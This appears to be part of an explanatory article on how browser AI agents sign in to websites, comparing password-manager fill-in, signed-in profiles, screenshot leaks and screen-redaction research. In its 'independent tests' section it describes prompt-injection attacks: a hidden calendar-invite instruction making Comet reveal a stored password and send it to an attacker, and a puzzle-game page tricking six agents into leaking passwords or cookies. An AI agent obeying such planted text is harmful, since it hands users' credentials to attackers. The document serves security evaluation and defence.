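The user can also take control of the whole cloud browser. OpenAI doesn't document whether screenshots stop while the user is in control. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for an earlier product that has since been withdrawn, did say that they stopped. If screenshots continue, they could capture a one-time code, which a login page may display in full even though it usually shows the password as dots.

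### When a password manager fills it in

A password manager stores passwords in encrypted form and enters them on the right sites. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* (July 2026 version) describes how one such program can sign Claude in to websites in Chrome. 1Password gives more detail on the steps:

1. Claude asks for a login for a particular site.
2. The 1Password app shows the user the request, and the user approves it, picks a different login or refuses.
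3. The app sends the approved login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension.
4. Claude stops reading the page.
5. The extension checks that the page matches the site saved with the login, then fills in the fields and submits the form.
6. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields. It then reports success or failure, and Claude starts reading the page again.

Claude receives the login's title, username and site address, but not the password or the one-time code. The extension discards its copy of the login when the task ends, or after nine hours at most.

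However, the password is briefly in the page. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on phishing attacks against web agents, cites earlier research showing that malicious scripts and browser extensions can read passwords after a password manager fills them in. 1Password accepts this risk for scripts on the destination site. If a hijacked agent could add its own script to the login page before step 4, the script might keep running while the model isn't reading the page. 1Password's description doesn't cover this case. An agent that can't run scripts in the browser avoids this problem, and in June 2026 OpenAI listed that restriction for the agent in its Atlas browser.

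Google's password manager signs Gemini in without sharing the password, according to the August 2026 version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The user's permission for a site lasts until they remove it, whereas 1Password asks again for each new agent session. Google's lasting permission therefore carries the same risk as Codex's "Always allow" setting for desktop apps.

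1Password for Claude works only on a Mac, and 1Password says the tool doesn't support passkeys. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys for one site, normally held in secure hardware, and the browser decides which site may use it. Ganesan points out that agents can't use passkeys directly and proposes a similar hardware-bound credential for agents. For now, a person has to sign in to any site that accepts only passkeys, though the site would still issue a cookie afterwards.

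### What independent tests found

No independent test of 1Password for Claude appears to be public. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports a test of an earlier integration between 1Password and Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The researchers stole passwords without defeating the process that fills them in.

The user received a calendar invitation with hidden instructions below the ordinary meeting details. When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, it opened 1Password's website. The 1Password extension was unlocked, and by default it could stay unlocked for up to eight hours, so it signed Comet in automatically. Comet then searched the user's stored logins, revealed one password and sent it with the username to the attacker's site as part of a web address.

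In a second demonstration, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account itself and sent the attacker the extra key needed to sign in on a new device. A second factor on the account would have kept the attacker out but wouldn't have prevented the first theft.

After Zenity Labs reported the attack in November 2025, 1Password added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling. With both on, the attack wouldn't have worked, but users had to turn them on themselves. Perplexity also made Comet ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions.

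Whenever Claude controls the browser, 1Password's extension now hides its interface and gives access only to logins the user has approved for the task. This should block the automatic sign-in that the attack relied on. It is less clear what would happen if the user had already signed in to 1Password's website in the same browser, because the cookie would still be there.

The security firm LayerX tested six AI browsers and extensions with a web page that disguised an attack as a puzzle game. The game first led the agent to treat wrong answers as correct, then directed it to copy a "hidden code" from another page. The code was a secret such as a saved password or session cookie. All six products, including OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Chrome extension, leaked data, according to Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026).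 OpenAI fixed the problem. Anthropic tried to, but LayerX says the fix failed.

Anthropic now reports that attacks on its Chrome extension succeed less than 0.08% of the time when the extension runs Claude Opus 4.8, based on internal tests that combine known techniques. LayerX used a different attack and told the companies about it between October 2025 and January 2026, so its result may not apply to the current version.

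These tests support a narrower claim than users may take from the advertising. A password manager can keep the password out of the model's context during sign-in, but it can't protect secrets on pages the agent can open afterwards. More people will soon depend on this distinction, because the company is extending the service to Meta's Muse and the Grok agent (McNeal, 2026, *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access*).

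### Using a profile that is already signed in

The agent can skip the login page if its browser already has the cookie. Gemini's auto browse can work in the user's own Chrome, with access to every site where they are signed in. OpenAI's Codex extension for Chrome also uses the user's existing profile, while the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app uses a separate one, according to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

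Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* (November 2026 version) describes a browser that starts with a separate profile and lets the user choose which sites' cookies to import from their normal browser. Every site on the list starts selected, so a user who clicks through without reading gives Claude the cookies for all of them. Banking and email sites are labelled and listed first. Anything the user signs in to in this browser remains available in later Cowork sessions on that computer.

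An imported cookie normally identifies the same login session as the original, so the site may be unable to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. Deleting the agent's copy leaves the original working, but signing the agent out at the site may sign the employee out too.

For tasks that don't need an account, such as comparing hotel prices, the agent can browse signed out, without access to the user's accounts. In June 2026, Atlas had a logged-out mode in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies. A hijacked agent in this mode could still send out information from its context, but it couldn't open the user's mailbox.

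| | OpenAI's cloud browser, November 2026 | Claude's browser tools, July–November 2026 | Gemini auto browse, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person sign in by hand? | Yes, in a secure form or by taking over | Yes, directly in the browser | Yes, by taking over |
| Can it use saved passwords? | Not those in the user's own browser | Yes, through 1Password in Chrome on a Mac | Yes, through Google Password Manager |
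| Does it start signed out? | Yes | In the built-in browser, but not in the user's Chrome | Not in the user's Chrome |
| Do screenshots stop during entry? | The model can't see the secure form, but OpenAI doesn't document takeover | Claude stops reading while 1Password fills, but Anthropic doesn't document typing by hand | Not documented |

### Secrets in screenshots

Keeping the password hidden doesn't protect secrets that appear later. Suppose the accounting site asks the employee to set up a second factor during a takeover, then displays ten recovery codes, each usable once in place of the phone. If the employee hands back control with that page still open, the agent's next screenshot puts the codes in the model's context, even if screenshots were paused during the takeover.

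A screenshot can also include a private message, a one-time code in an email preview or an API key on a settings page. A filter that searches text for keys would miss all of these unless it first converted the image to text.

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. The user can reopen side-panel conversations on other devices. Anthropic may also keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of an automated safety check. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts.

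OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT agent kept screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and OpenAI then removed them within 90 days. For the current cloud browser, OpenAI refers users to their data settings and doesn't say how long it keeps screenshots. An employee who notices recovery codes in a screenshot should replace the codes at the accounting site instead of relying on deletion.

Developers who build their own agents have more control. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, as of October 2026, the developer's application takes each screenshot and sends it to Claude, so the application can remove secrets from the image first. It must also keep the original images out of its logs.

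### Can software black out the secrets?

*MaskClaw* (2026) describes a program that examines screenshots on the user's device. It can let an image through, hide parts of it or ask the user. When it hides something, the model receives

I_safe = redact(I, B*)

where I is the original screenshot and B* is the set of regions to hide. The program chooses B* from B, the regions it has managed to locate. It can't hide a recovery code that it never located, so the protection depends on how well it reads the screen.

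Hiding too much can stop the agent from doing its job. *CAPED* (2026), a system for phone agents, covers private regions of the screen but keeps the layout, and it replaces names with consistent labels so that the agent can still tell people apart. If the agent tries to use a hidden region, the system can ask the user to reveal it for that one action. The published evaluation mainly covers the automatic masking, not how well users decide what to reveal.

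*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for screen agents, reports how masking private information affected an Android agent. In three rounds, the researchers hid 1.56%, 28.50% and 62.98% of this information, depending on its risk level. The agent did worse with masking than with the full screen, even when it could still see the private details its task required. It did worse still when those details were hidden too.

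It would be safer to keep recovery codes and unrelated messages off the expenses agent's screen. An administrator can set up the second factor in another browser, and the agent's profile doesn't need a mailbox.

### The expenses agent on an accounting website

If the new accounting site has an API, the company should use it through a credential broker instead of signing in through a browser. Otherwise, the best arrangement combines several of those above. The agent keeps its separate machine and a login that can only enter totals, and its browser profile contains only this account. A password manager fills in the password after the employee approves, and the agent's code can't reach the profile or run scripts in the page. After the agent enters the totals, the harness signs the account out at the site and deletes the profile.

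The employee has to be present once a month for this, which is a small burden. A daily unattended task would be harder, because the company would have to leave a working cookie in the profile or let the password manager sign in without anyone approving it.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on whether to use their browser agents for financial work. OpenAI lists updating records in accounting software as an example task for its cloud browser. Anthropic warns against managing financial accounts with computer use, and the warning also applies to its browser tools.

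The main remaining risk is what the agent does while it is signed in, which 1Password states its guarantees don't cover. A hostile receipt could lead the agent to enter $12,845 instead of $1,284.50, and the site would accept the entry because it came from an authorised account. The employee therefore has to compare the totals with the finance service's records before posting them.
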